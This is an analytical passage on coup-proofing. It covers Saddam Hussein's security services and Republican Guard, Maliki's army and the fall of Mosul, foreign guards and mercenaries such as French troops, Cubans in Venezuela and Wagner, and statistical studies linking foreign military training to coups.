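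The regime then created more security services and kept reorganising them. By 2003 a senior commander had to deal with at least five: the Special Security Organization, the Iraqi Intelligence Service, the Directorate of General Security, military intelligence and the Republican Guard's own security office. In the Guard, the Special Security Organization had an officer with 15 to 20 staff at each division's headquarters and another officer in each brigade. The Guard's intelligence officers reported to that organization, not to the generals they served.

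The security services recorded meetings, tapped telephones and questioned the sentries at officers' homes about how the officers lived. One man spent six months in jail for a joke about the Republican Guard's security office. Before each staff meeting, Hamdani made sure every spy was present, including those he was not supposed to know about, because a spy who missed it might report it to Baghdad as a secret gathering. He held his private conversations in a walled garden.

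A high-level official said that the security services wanted one officer in five to inform on colleagues and often exceeded that target. If one in five informed and plotters picked their partners at random, a plot of five officers would have a 33 per cent chance of containing no informer, and a plot of ten an 11 per cent chance. Real plotters choose friends and relatives, so their odds would be better. But officers would also know about the informers, which would deter most of them from ever suggesting a plot.

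Rivalry between the services helped keep them honest about each other. A 1996 directive barred employees of different agencies from communicating without a direct order from Saddam or his secretary, so that two chiefs could not quietly agree to overlook something. Rivalry did less to improve the quality of their reports, because an agency that feared being accused of missing a threat had every reason to pass on nonsense. In 2001, for example, General Security warned Saddam that the name of the cartoon character Pokémon meant "I am Jewish" in Hebrew and that Iraqi children were fond of the character.

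### Tikrit, marriage and shared guilt

Surveillance was expensive, and Saddam preferred to start with people who had reason to be loyal. When the Baath Party took power in 1968, three of the five members of its Revolutionary Command Council came from Tikrit, and two of those were related. This dependence on Tikrit embarrassed the leadership so much that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed a tribe or birthplace. The party's files still recorded every member's tribe, and Saddam used them to put men he trusted in important posts and move those he doubted to marginal ones.

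In the late 1980s, Saddam's tribe, the Al-Bu Nasir, made up 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population of some 17 million. It had roughly 2,400 men aged 20 to 39, too few to fill a brigade. Because the tribe was so small, the Republican Guard was already recruiting from other tribes by 1982, particularly the Jubbur. After 1991 Saddam also had sheikhs swear loyalty on behalf of their whole tribes and run local militias, although the Baath Party had once condemned tribalism as a relic of colonial rule.

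A family connection gave one commander freedom that others lacked. The head of the Guard's Al-Nida division was the son of one of Saddam's cousins. In the autumn of 2002 one of the division's armoured brigades trained for several weeks longer than in earlier cycles, and another brigade practised fighting in towns. The division also moved a brigade to a new garrison before the war with little interference from above, and its commander spoke directly to neighbouring generals during the fighting. The head of the Guard's Baghdad Division needed permission from above to move a brigade or anything larger. When asked to explain the difference, the Al-Nida commander said, "I am a Tikriti and other commanders were not."

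The al-Nida division's privileges made it better prepared, but did not ensure that it would fight to the end. It had almost 14,000 troops and 550 armoured vehicles before the war. When it was ordered in early April to form the last line outside Baghdad, it could move only about 1,000 troops and 50 vehicles because of bombing and desertion.

Marriage ties were no more dependable. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials, the brothers Hussein Kamel and Saddam Kamel. Both men fled to Jordan in 1995, returned the next year after promises of a pardon, and were killed by their own relatives. A son-in-law owes his position to the ruler, but he also knows a great deal and may come to think he could rule in his place.

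Shared guilt also bound men to the regime. One account of the 1979 purge says that the men promoted to replace the victims supplied the firing squads. Quinlivan argues that members of the security services could not change sides in a coup because their victims would never forgive them. He cites a prison that Kurdish rebels captured from 300 secret policemen and guards, none of whom survived. The case shows what such men had to fear, but it is weaker evidence that fear made them fight, since the rebels may have killed people who had stopped resisting. The records of Argentina's secret police left open what holds people to a regime that no longer has promotions to offer. Complicity offers an answer, because fear of punishment can still hold them.

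### The war with Iran

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980 and at first kept the Republican Guard, then a single mechanised brigade, at home. The army reached the city of Khorramshahr within days but could not clear out the Iranian infantry. The city fell on 24 October, after the Guard and a special forces brigade took a rushed course in street fighting and joined the attack. Even during the battle, part of the Guard went back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

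Iran retook Khorramshahr in 1982. Iraqi commanders had learned to wait for instructions from Baghdad, and Saddam had some of them shot for losing battles, which made the others even more cautious. In February 1986 Iranian troops crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway and seized the Fao peninsula, next to Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Hamdani says at least 51,000 Iraqis died in that battle.

The loss of Fao seems to have made Saddam more afraid of Iran than of his own generals. The Guard had grown to seven brigades by 1986. In March 1987 he reportedly met his commanders and party leaders to discuss whether Iraq would lose the war by fighting only on the defensive. They decided to build a force that could attack, and the Guard expanded to 28 brigades under six commands, each about the size of a division.

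A force of that size could not consist only of Tikritis, so the regime transferred able officers and soldiers from the regular army and drafted college students. In Talmadge's account of the war, Saddam also gave merit more weight in promotions, allowed long and realistic exercises, and gave commanders in the Guard and some army units more say over operations. Before attacking Fao, troops rehearsed on mock-ups of the terrain.

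In April 1988 Iraqi forces retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days, and they won several more battles before Iran accepted a ceasefire in July. The state and its ruler were the same as in 1986, so poverty or national character cannot explain the improvement. But Iraq also used nerve gas and had foreign help with intelligence, and Iran was close to exhaustion. The army's new freedom was also limited. Saddam had allowed it to carry out a good plan well, which requires much less trust than letting officers depart from a plan that is failing. Staffs planned the 1988 offensives in great detail, and the Joint Center for Operational Analysis found that Iraqi officers in 2003 still thought of battle as something to choreograph in advance.

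The regime also kept safeguards against a coup while it loosened control. It added many new brigades in a short time without giving any single commander the largest share, and it kept some Guard units protecting the capital. The army's success did not lead to a coup, and most of the senior generals of those last two years kept their posts or were promoted. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis gives a darker account, in which able officers died unless they were lucky enough to retire. Both accounts could be true if Saddam tolerated his successful generals at first and became less tolerant in the 1990s.

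### From Kuwait to the revolts of 1991

The enlarged Guard led the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam had discussed the decision only with his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, leaving out the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji. In September, al-Khazraji reported that war with the United States was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him.

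During the ground war of 1991, the Republican Guard's Baghdad Division seems to have stayed in or near the capital. Several more Guard infantry divisions were forming in the area and never went to Kuwait. The Guard units that faced the American-led coalition suffered heavily and achieved little. A few weeks later the Guard crushed the Shiite and Kurdish revolts that followed the defeat, killing tens of thousands of people.

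The 1991 revolts shaped Saddam's military priorities more than the Gulf War did. According to a senior Republican Guard officer, he gave the armed forces three priorities, in this order: protecting the regime, countering threats from neighbouring countries, and defending against another American attack. Official Iraqi studies of the war concluded that the Guard had won by avoiding destruction.

At a conference in December 1995, Hamdani proposed turning the heavy army into light infantry that could fight a guerrilla war, since the Americans would destroy anything larger. Saddam accused him of thinking like an American. Other speakers who had meant to say something similar changed their talks. The air force had planned to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but instead predicted that its strength would grow.

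### The defence of Baghdad in 2003

By the time of the invasion, precautions against a coup affected even the smallest details of command. Officers on neighbouring stretches of the front could not coordinate their plans. One Guard corps commander had to send out reconnaissance patrols to find the Iraqi units beside him. Hamdani commanded the Al-Nida and Baghdad divisions but could not officially ask them about missions they had received directly from headquarters. On 2 April, a week before Baghdad fell, he was still requesting permission to move single brigades. The commander of the Special Republican Guard, which was to make the last stand, said he had never coordinated with any other force.

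Iraq had a conventional defence plan, with fallback lines along the Tigris and Euphrates. On 18 December 2002 the Guard's chief of staff replaced it with a map of Baghdad surrounded by four coloured rings. When the Americans reached a ring, all the units there were to withdraw together to the next one on Saddam's order. At the red ring they were to fight to the death. The plan took no account of the rivers and bridges around the city. It also required divisions to coordinate their timing closely, although their commanders were afraid to be seen talking to each other. Hamdani objected to the plan. Saddam's younger son, Qusay, supervised the Guard, although he had spent only a brief time at the front in 1984. He told Hamdani that the president had already signed it.

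Four days before the invasion, Saddam settled the details of four regional commands, each under a relative or political ally with no experience of manoeuvring large forces. The arrangement would have let each region deal with an uprising if bombing cut it off from Baghdad. In the war against a foreign army, politicians ran the battle along the Euphrates and sent in the reports. The defence minister, a respected former corps commander, said he had become little more than an assistant gathering information for Qusay.

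The Joint Center for Operational Analysis says in one place that Saddam's greatest fear was a coup and in another that it was a popular revolt. The two threats require opposite arrangements, because troops close to a city can quickly put down an uprising there but can also seize its government. Saddam's deputy Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri recognised this in 1995, when he advised cutting off any units near the cities from local people and even from party officials. Saddam responded by keeping the army out of the capital and relying on militias elsewhere. He also left bridges standing that the Americans would use, because he expected to need them to move troops against rebels.

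The militias took weapons and recruits from the army and gave little in return. Officials assured a military adviser that 30,000 members of the Quds Army, a regional militia, were ready in one area of the south, but he found fewer than a tenth of that number. The Fedayeen Saddam, a smaller and more fanatical force, attacked armoured columns and died in the thousands. Its regulations prescribed execution for any section leader whose section was defeated, and for any platoon commander who had two sections defeated.

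At the end of March, as American troops prepared to push through the gap near Karbala, Saddam decided that their advance was a feint and that the main attack would come from Jordan. He ordered units to move, which exposed them to air attack and weakened the defence against the real advance. His staff might have talked him out of it if they had been free to argue.

The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concludes that no Iraqi plan could have closed the gap between the two sides, so none of this decided who won. But Hamdani's proposal to fight in the towns would probably have caused the invaders many more casualties, and that difference is a fair measure of how much coup-proofing weakened Iraq's defence in 2003. A delay of some weeks might also have mattered a good deal to Saddam, who was counting on France and Russia to stop the war.

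### The plots and how they failed

Most of what is known about conspiracies against the regime comes from exiles, defectors and foreign officials, and their accounts differ in detail. The best-known cases are these:

| Year | Plotters | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Nazim Kzar, the party's security chief | The president's plane was late, and Kzar fled |
| 1979 | Senior Baath Party members, according to Saddam | Saddam announced the plot himself, and it may never have existed |
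| 1990 | Officers from the Jubbur tribe | The authorities discovered it before the attempt |
| 1995 | Soldiers led by an officer of the Dulaym tribe, after the execution of a Dulaymi general | Loyal troops defeated them west of Baghdad |
| 1996 | Officers in touch with exiles and the American CIA | Iraqi intelligence had infiltrated the network |

The security services caught the plots of 1990 and 1996 in advance, and an armed force defeated the mutiny of 1995, so detection and force each seem to have worked at least once. The Jubbur and Dulaym tribes had both supplied the regime with officers. Recruiting from allied tribes gave Saddam more men, but it also brought into the army groups of people with the mutual trust that plotters usually lack.

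Iraqi officers carried out six coups between 1936 and 1941 that succeeded at least for a time, and several more between 1958 and 1968. They never succeeded again after July 1968. But the regime acquired its parallel forces, its secret police and a great deal of oil money at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which of them helped Saddam survive.

The sanctions of the 1990s help to separate the effect of oil money from that of Saddam's other defenses against coups. From August 1990 until the end of 1996, Iraq could legally export very little oil. Ordinary salaries became almost worthless, but the regime still found enough money to pay its inner forces. Plots became more frequent, as one would expect if money had been buying goodwill, but none succeeded. Oil was probably important in building the system and less important in keeping Saddam alive once the system existed.

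Terror is harder to separate from structure, because informers were part of both. In 1982, with the war going badly, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice, and the health minister suggested that he step down for a while. A relative of the minister, who himself later ran Iraq's arms industry, said that Saddam had the minister taken away and sent his body home in pieces. The other ministers then agreed that the president must stay. Besides punishing opponents, this kind of terror keeps officers from knowing how many others would join a coup, because everyone praises the president in public.

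Saddam was also lucky. Kzar might well have succeeded if the plane had landed on time, and in 1991 the coalition stopped short of Baghdad and stood aside while the Guard put down the revolts. But luck is a better explanation for one or two escapes than for more than twenty years of survival. The most reasonable reading is that surveillance and fear kept most plots small, that the rings of troops left small plots with little chance, and that on at least one early occasion neither safeguard was in place and the outcome depended on luck.

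### Maliki and the loss of Mosul

The United States dissolved Saddam's army in 2003 and trained a new one. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, soon had his own reasons to distrust it. He issued orders through a personal military office that bypassed the defence ministry, and he favoured loyal commanders, most of them fellow Shiites. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Most estimates put the initial attacking force below 2,000. On paper, the government had many times that number of soldiers and police there. Senior commanders left, their troops deserted, and the city fell within a week.

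Maliki's appointments were only part of the cause. Later that year his successor, Haider al-Abadi, announced that the army had been paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist or never reported for duty. The government may have tolerated this corruption to keep officers content, or it may have been unable to stop it. Chimente (2019), in *From Republics of Armies to Kata'ibs of Militia, Sheikhs, and Warlords*, argues that armed power in Iraq had come to follow ethnic, tribal and sectarian lines and that the central government was too weak to control it. On that view, a less suspicious prime minister would have had much the same army.

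According to Hamilton College, De Bruin argued in July 2014 that Maliki's choices were rational. A coup is far more serious for a leader personally than a military defeat, and she thinks the evidence shows that coup-proofing works. She expected the army's weakness to outlast Maliki because the next prime minister would face the same incentives.

Whether the argument holds depends on how often defeat removes a ruler from office, as some invented figures show. Suppose appointing officers for loyalty cuts a ruler's yearly chance of falling to a coup from 5 to 2 per cent but raises the chance of a major defeat from 2 to 8 per cent. If one defeat in four removes the ruler, the total risk of losing office falls from 5.5 to 4 per cent, while the country suffers four times as many defeats. If every defeat removes the ruler, the total risk rises from 7 to 10 per cent, and the appointments are a mistake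 even for a ruler who cares only about staying in power.

Maliki lost office over the fall of Mosul, but he resigned under political pressure in August 2014 and stayed in politics, a much milder fate than most leaders ousted in coups can expect. Saddam had also survived defeats in 1982, 1986 and 1991, when his enemies did not reach Baghdad. American forces captured the city in 2003, and an Iraqi court had him hanged three years later.

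## Foreign troops and mercenaries as regime guards

Saddam Hussein's tribe was too small to fill his guard, so he recruited from allied tribes, and members of two of those tribes later plotted against him. Other rulers have relied on foreign guards, including French paratroopers, Cuban intelligence officers, Pakistani policemen and Russian mercenaries.

### Why a ruler might prefer foreigners

Foreign guards have no home region to favour, no relatives in the opposition and few friends in the army to bring into a plot. They depend on the ruler for their pay and often for their safety, since the population may hate them. They would also find it hard to govern in his place.

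McMahon and Slantchev's model shows why this last point matters. In their notation, a coup pays if *Q*(*P* − *b*) > *c*, where ruling in person is worth 1. Suppose that ruling is worth only *v* to a foreign commander, because the population would not accept him for long. The condition becomes

*Q*(*Pv* − *b*) > *c*.

Suppose *P* is 0.9 and *Q* is 0.8, with *b* and *c* kept at 0.25 and 0.30. For a local commander, *v* is 1 and the left side is 0.52, so he gains from a coup. For a foreigner with a *v* of 0.3, the left side is about 0.02, so he stays loyal. But if a local rival offers him rewards worth 0.75 for help in taking power, the left side rises to 0.34 and he too gains from a coup. Hiring foreigners therefore protects a ruler better against a guard commander who wants to be president than against one who would install somebody else for a reward.

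Foreign guards also have drawbacks that local ones do not. If another government sends them, they obey that government, whose aims may change. They take money and prestige from the national army, which may resent them even more than it would a local rival. Because they can go home, they are also much less bound to the regime by fear of revenge, which may have kept Saddam's secret policemen loyal.

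Each of these matters more or less depending on whether the foreigners are a patron's troops, bodyguards on loan, recruits in the national forces or employees of a company.

### France as a patron

On the night of 17 February 1964, about 150 Gabonese soldiers and gendarmes seized President Léon M'ba and announced a new government. France had a defence agreement with Gabon and interests in its uranium and oil. Charles de Gaulle sent paratroopers from bases in Senegal and Congo, and they began landing in Libreville the next day. They took the rebels' camp on 19 February, and M'ba was soon back in office. The agreement required Gabon's government to request intervention, and the vice-president reportedly signed a request after the operation had started.

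M'ba died in office in 1967. His successor, Omar Bongo, ruled until 2009 and Bongo's son Ali until 2023, with French troops based in the capital throughout. Gabon is therefore the usual example of a garrison that works. Elsewhere France made different choices:

| Year and country | What France did | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 1963, Congo-Brazzaville | Had troops nearby but did not use them to save the president | Fulbert Youlou resigned |
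| 1964, Gabon | Sent paratroopers | Léon M'ba returned to office |
| 1979, Central African Republic | Sent troops to replace the emperor while he was abroad | Jean-Bédel Bokassa lost power |
| 1999, Côte d'Ivoire | Had several hundred troops near Abidjan but only helped the president leave | Henri Konan Bédié went into exile |
| 2023, Niger | Condemned the coup but did not use its 1,500 or so troops against it | Mohamed Bazoum remained a prisoner |
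| 2023, Gabon | Condemned the coup but kept its troops in their camp | Ali Bongo lost power |

The table covers only selected cases, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate, but it shows that the presence of French troops did not determine whether a coup succeeded. France had soldiers in Gabon when the 2023 coup succeeded, but had to fly in most of the force that defeated the 1964 coup. A rescue would have been harder in 2023 because the Gabonese army was much larger and the plotters included the head of the guard. But France had also given up its policy of rescuing presidents. From the 1990s, French governments saw such operations as costly and embarrassing, especially after the genocide in Rwanda, whose government France had armed.

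A ruler protected by foreign troops can become vulnerable when they leave, as happened in Gambia. In 1981 rebels seized the capital while President Dawda Jawara was in London, and Senegalese troops restored him to power. The troops stayed until 1989, when the two governments fell out. In 1994 a few junior officers overthrew Jawara, and Senegal did not intervene.

France has since lost most of its African bases. Its troops left Mali in 2022, Burkina Faso and Niger in 2023, and Chad, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal in 2025, leaving Djibouti as its one large permanent base on the continent. Officers who had taken power in coups forced them out of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. A garrison that doesn't intervene against a coup may therefore be expelled by the new rulers and be unable to oppose the next one.

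#### The rescue of Benin's government

Other African governments have taken over part of this role. On 7 December 2025, members of Benin's special forces seized the national television station in Cotonou, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. The attempt collapsed within hours, according to *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026). Loyal troops fought it with help from Nigerian air strikes and an intervention by ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. France provided surveillance and logistical support.

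ECOWAS had also threatened to use force after the 2023 coup in Niger, but did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) concludes that reversing a coup often requires quick action and depends on how much support and control the original leader keeps. In Benin, Talon's guard had kept him out of the plotters' hands, so he could ask for help and Nigeria could bomb a few positions without endangering him. In Niger, the guard held the president prisoner, and the rest of the army soon accepted the new rulers.

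Foreign help probably shortened the fight in Benin, but the plotters had already failed to capture the president. The foreign air strikes on the plotters may have mattered most because they gave undecided officers strong evidence of which side would win.

Governments in the region also have a selfish reason to help each other. Cottiero (2020) found that African leaders with a high risk of a coup and poor human rights records contributed more consistently to regional security missions between 1990 and 2015. These leaders have the most to gain from a custom of mutual rescue, because fewer democratic governments would want to save them. Nigeria also had more direct reasons, since Benin is its neighbour and jihadist groups have been moving south towards both countries.

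### Bodyguards on loan

A bodyguard is already at the palace when a coup begins, while a garrison may be hours away. After Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, Morocco lent him several hundred soldiers as a presidential guard. Foreigners were useful because they did not share local beliefs and loyalties. Moroccans reportedly also made up the firing squad that executed Macías, because local soldiers feared his supposed magical powers.

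Obiang remained in power for more than four decades, through several alleged plots and coup attempts. It is hard to say how much of his survival he owed to the Moroccans, because he also filled the army's senior posts with relatives and, from the 1990s, had oil money to distribute. The Moroccans were probably most valuable in the first years, when he had just shown other officers that a president could be overthrown and had little money to pay them.

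#### The Cubans in Venezuela

Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez from power for two days in April 2002. He later turned to Cuba for help watching his army, and agreements signed in 2008 let Cuban advisers train and reorganise Venezuelan military intelligence. Under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, Cuba supplied bodyguards, operatives and analysts who worked like a parallel secret service (Bloomberg Government, *Cubans Are ‘Scared and Nervous’ After US Attack Destroys Morale*, 2026). In return, Venezuela sent heavily discounted fuel that covered about a third of Cuba's needs.

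Cuba had an unusually strong interest in the survival of Venezuela's government, because a new president might have stopped sending it fuel. The Cubans therefore had reason to report a plot even if the plotters offered them good terms. The arrangement also combined two methods of coup-proofing, since the same ally guarded the president and helped look for disloyal officers. No coup removed Maduro, despite years of economic collapse and an opposition call in 2019 for a military uprising, which few soldiers joined.

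On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Maduro. Cuba announced that 32 of its officers had died. AP's *Cuba says 32 Cuban officers were killed in US operation in Venezuela* (2026) reports that they were on a mission at the Venezuelan government's request, but their exact work was unclear. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Cubans, not Venezuelans, had guarded Maduro and that they entirely controlled his internal security apparatus (NTD, *Cuba Says 32 Cuban Officers Killed in US Military Operation in Venezuela*). Rubio had an interest in presenting Maduro as a foreign puppet, so his claim about the security apparatus deserves more doubt than his claim about the guards.

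Airwars cites a count by Venezuelan monitors of 55 deaths in the attack, including the 32 Cubans. If the count is right, more than half of the dead were Cubans, who made up a tiny part of the forces in the country. This suggests that the Cubans were close to Maduro and did not run away, although bombs may have killed some before they could flee.

The raid is weak evidence of how well the Cubans protected Maduro against his own army, because no bodyguard of that size could have stopped the United States. Their presence may have increased the danger from outside, because Washington objected to Cuban influence in Venezuela. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over after his capture, so the attack removed the ruler but left much of the regime in place.

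### Foreign recruits in national forces

Some governments recruit foreigners individually into their own forces, so no foreign patron can order them home. Bahrain, where the royal family is Sunni and most citizens are Shiite, has long recruited Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen into its police, national guard and army, and has given some of them citizenship.

By recruiting abroad, Bahrain avoids Quinlivan's limit on how many guards a small trusted group can supply, because Pakistan alone has far more potential recruits than Bahrain could pay. Granting these recruits citizenship also slowly enlarges the trusted group itself. Many Shiites see this as an attempt to change the country's religious balance, and they resent that foreigners hold police jobs largely closed to Shiites. During the unrest of 2011, mobs attacked Pakistani residents, including labourers with no connection to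 the police.

In 2010 the United Arab Emirates hired Reflex Responses, a firm linked to Erik Prince, the founder of the security company Blackwater, to build a battalion of 800 foreign troops. The contract was worth about 529 million dollars, and many of the recruits were Colombian. The battalion's possible tasks included guarding oil installations and putting down revolts. Such a unit makes sense for a state with few, rich citizens, who have better-paid options than guard duty.

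Foreign recruits protect a ruler least against his own family. They have no stake in a quarrel between father and son, and the winner will control their pay. In Qatar, whose army employed many foreigners, the crown prince deposed his father in 1995 without serious resistance. In Oman, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him in 1970 with British help. British officers commanded the sultan's army, and many of its soldiers were Baluchis from overseas. The foreign soldiers went on to serve Qaboos.

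### Hired companies

#### Bob Denard in the Comoros

In May 1978, the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, with about 50 men. He overthrew the president and restored a former president, Ahmed Abdallah. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the landing was not a coup, because Denard's men did not belong to the Comorian state. They soon became part of it through the presidential guard that Denard built, in which a few dozen European officers commanded several hundred Comorians. The guard was stronger than the regular army.

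South Africa paid for the guard, and in return got a listening post and a way to evade trade sanctions. Abdallah therefore could neither afford nor command his own guard. He survived several attempts to remove him in the 1980s, but by 1989 South Africa wanted to end its support, and France wanted Denard gone. Abdallah was preparing to break up the guard when he died of gunshot wounds in his palace that November, with Denard in the room. Denard said that a bodyguard had fired by mistake, and a French court acquitted him of murder ten years later.

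The guard then controlled the islands for nearly three weeks. Denard could hold the capital but not get recognition or money, and he left when French troops arrived. In 1995 he returned with some 30 men and deposed another president. He again gave the formal leadership to Comorians, and a French force captured him within about a week. His career fits the model's distinction between ruling and selling the presidency. He could remove presidents, but each time he needed a local politician to take the office and a foreign state to tolerate the result.

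#### Wagner in the Central African Republic

Several foreign forces had guarded Central African presidents before Russia's Wagner company arrived. Libyan troops helped President Ange-Félix Patassé defeat a coup attempt in 2001. They later left, and in March 2003 his former army chief, François Bozizé, took the capital. Bozizé had Chadian support and Chadian guards. Chad withdrew the guards in 2012, and rebels drove Bozizé out a few months later. Both men lost power soon after a patron lost interest in them, although a patron may also leave because it expects its client to fall.

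Wagner began work in the Central African Republic in 2018, under President Faustin-Archange Touadéra. It trained soldiers, supplied bodyguards and advisers, and gained access to gold and timber. When a rebel coalition that included former president François Bozizé advanced on the capital at the end of 2020, Wagner, Rwandan troops and United Nations peacekeepers stopped it. Rwandans have also helped to protect the president. Touadéra thus uses foreign forces to counterbalance each other. Neither Wagner nor the Rwandans can easily remove him if the other objects, and he would still have protection if one left.

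Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a mutiny in Russia in 2023 and died in a plane crash two months later. The Russian government then set out to replace the company abroad with Africa Corps, which is under the defence ministry. Faustin-Archange Touadéra, president of the Central African Republic, was reportedly reluctant, partly because the Russian government wanted cash instead of the minerals Wagner had taken. A company paid in mining rights has its own reason to keep a ruler in power, whereas a ruler who pays a government depends more on how important he is to it compared with its other concerns.

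#### Mali's junta at the end of 2026

Assimi Goïta, a special forces colonel, led coups in Mali in August 2020 and May 2021. Wagner's men arrived at the end of 2021, reportedly for about $10 million a month. Africa Corps replaced them in 2025. Africa Corps has around 2,500 men in Mali, according to Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026).

Mali has about 24 million people and roughly one Russian fighter for every 10,000 of them, about a twentieth of the ratio of police to population that Quinlivan reported for the United States. There are enough Russians to help hold an airport and a presidential palace, but too few to police the country, and the insurgents have exploited this. Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026) recounts how, in April 2026, jihadists killed the defence minister with a car bomb at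 his home in the garrison town of Kati and announced a blockade of the capital.

Russia responded with more force. Air and drone strikes had more than doubled since April, and recorded deaths from them had risen by nearly 150 per cent, according to an analysis reported by Reuters. Goïta met Vladimir Putin in Moscow in October, and in November he presented the army with a transport aircraft and six helicopters (PlaneteAfrique, *Mali : de nouveaux aéronefs russes, mais le JNIM progresse*, 2026). Garofalo (2026) judges in *Mounting Insurgent Pressure Tests Russia's Africa Corps Strategy in Mali* that the Russians keep substantial combat power but struggle to turn it into lasting control of territory.

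The arrangement has become a greater burden for both Mali's government and the Russians. Africa Corps has asked the government for more fuel, which a blockaded country can hardly spare (Africa Intelligence's *Africa Corps letter calls on Assimi Goïta to provide greater resources* (2026)). Militarnyi's *JNIM Claims More Than 40 Russian Mercenaries Killed or Wounded in Mali* (2026) reports that JNIM, the main jihadist coalition, claims to have inflicted those casualties in two weeks of November, but the insurgents are the only source for the figure. Garofalo also mentions an earlier political overture from JNIM to the Russian contingent. Insurgents can hope to bargain with foreign guards separately from the government because the guards can leave the country.

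Goïta was still in power at the beginning of December 2026. His government says it defeated a coup attempt in 2022, and in August 2025 it arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged plot. If the 2025 plot was real, Mali's own security services seem to have caught it before any Russian had to fight. The Russians may still discourage officers from attempting a coup. But Goïta's position looks like another case of risk substitution, because his foreign guards offer some protection against his own officers while the war they came to win has moved closer to the capital.

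### What cross-national studies find

Studies comparing countries with and without foreign support find that coup risk varies considerably with the kind of support. *US Military Deployments and the Risk of Coup d'État* (2023) found that coups between 1951 and 2019 were less likely where American troops were present. Allen, Campbell and colleagues suggest that the troops strengthen the government and also make a successful coup less rewarding, since the new rulers could lose American support. One difficulty is that the United States keeps many troops in countries such as Germany and Japan, where a coup would be unlikely anyway.

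*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (2026) covers defence cooperation agreements in 160 countries from 1980 to 2010. These treaties arrange training, joint exercises and arms purchases but do not oblige anyone to fight. The odds of a coup attempt were less than half as high in countries with at least one agreement as in countries with none. For a country with a 5 per cent yearly risk, that would mean a risk of about 2.6 per cent or less. Each further agreement was associated with a smaller reduction, and there was no clear difference beyond eight or ten. Formal alliances were not associated with fewer coups.

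The proposed explanation addresses the promise problem in the formal models, since a government cannot easily turn a foreign training course or a fighter jet into money for schools. Breaking the agreement would also offend the foreign partner. Soldiers who stage a coup risk losing these benefits, as happened to Egypt's army for a time in 2013 and to Niger's in 2023, but the prospect of losing aid evidently did not stop either coup.

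Agreements spread rapidly after 1990, when coups were becoming rarer for other reasons. The study allows for time trends and also uses neighbouring countries' agreements to predict a country's own. This method works only if neighbours' agreements affect a country's coup risk solely through its own agreements, which is doubtful because a calmer region could itself reduce the risk. The association is probably real, but half may overstate the effect.

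In *Up in Arms*, Casey finds that dictators with American backing during the Cold War lasted no longer than those without outside help. In his data, French and British sponsorship did not lengthen survival either, but Soviet sponsorship did. He argues that the United States encouraged strong, independent armies like its own, some of which staged coups, while the Soviet Union put armies under the control of the ruling party. On this view, a patron protects its client mainly by changing the client's own forces, and sending troops matters less.

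Foreign backing may also lead a ruler to share less power at home, because a ruler who expects to be rescued has less need to include rivals. Roessler's work suggests that excluded rivals may then rebel. *Military Aid, Regime Vulnerability and the Escalation of Political Violence* (Boutton, 2021) finds that American military aid increased violence against the government in new democracies and in dictatorships built around one person, but not in other established dictatorships.

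Coup-proofing may, however, make it harder for a ruler to find a foreign protector. McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, find that coup-proofed regimes are less likely to form alliances under some conditions. An army that fights badly makes its government a poor ally, which limits Brown, Fariss and McMahon's argument that rulers can use alliances to make up for weakening their armies.

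### Does training foreign armies cause coups?

Patrons often train the client's soldiers instead of sending their own. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, examined two American training programmes in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. The larger, International Military Education and Training (IMET), brings foreign officers to American courses that include lessons on civilian control of the army. Countries had a military-backed coup attempt in 5.3 per cent of the years in which they received IMET training and 2.7 per cent of the years in which they did not. After controls for wealth, past coups and other differences, training still roughly doubled the risk, from 1 per cent to 2 per cent a year in the average case (*Europe is training military forces in weak states*).

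Savage and Caverley argue that a government can use foreign money or equipment to free up funds for a rival guard, but skill and prestige stay with the officers who acquired them. Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had trained in the United States and wore a US Marine Corps badge that set him apart from his colleagues. As this argument predicts, American training was associated with coups, while other American military aid had no clear association with them. American policy should also make the link with training harder to detect, because the United States cuts off training after many coups and so tends to train armies that have not staged one recently.

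Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, reply that this result covers only two of some 34 American training programmes. They found no relationship between American training and coups, even in the programmes most similar to IMET. They also cite RAND research that casts doubt on the link and a dissertation by Renanah Miles Joyce, who found that American training in Africa on average reduced the army's involvement in politics. American programmes trained 2.4 million people between 1999 and 2016, so it is unsurprising that some coup leaders were among them. Goïta had attended American and German courses, and two of his fellow plotters had reportedly just been in Moscow.

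The point about numbers is enough to dismiss the anecdotes, but not the statistical result, which compares countries with more and less training. Savage and Caverley chose IMET partly because it trains officers, who are in a position to lead a coup, while other programmes reach many ordinary soldiers. Combining all programmes could therefore hide a real effect. A later study described by PRI (2022) singles out IMET, though it cannot show whether the programme attracts future coup leaders or creates them. *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization* (Scharpf and Savage, 2025) examines what the courses teach, which earlier studies mostly ignored.

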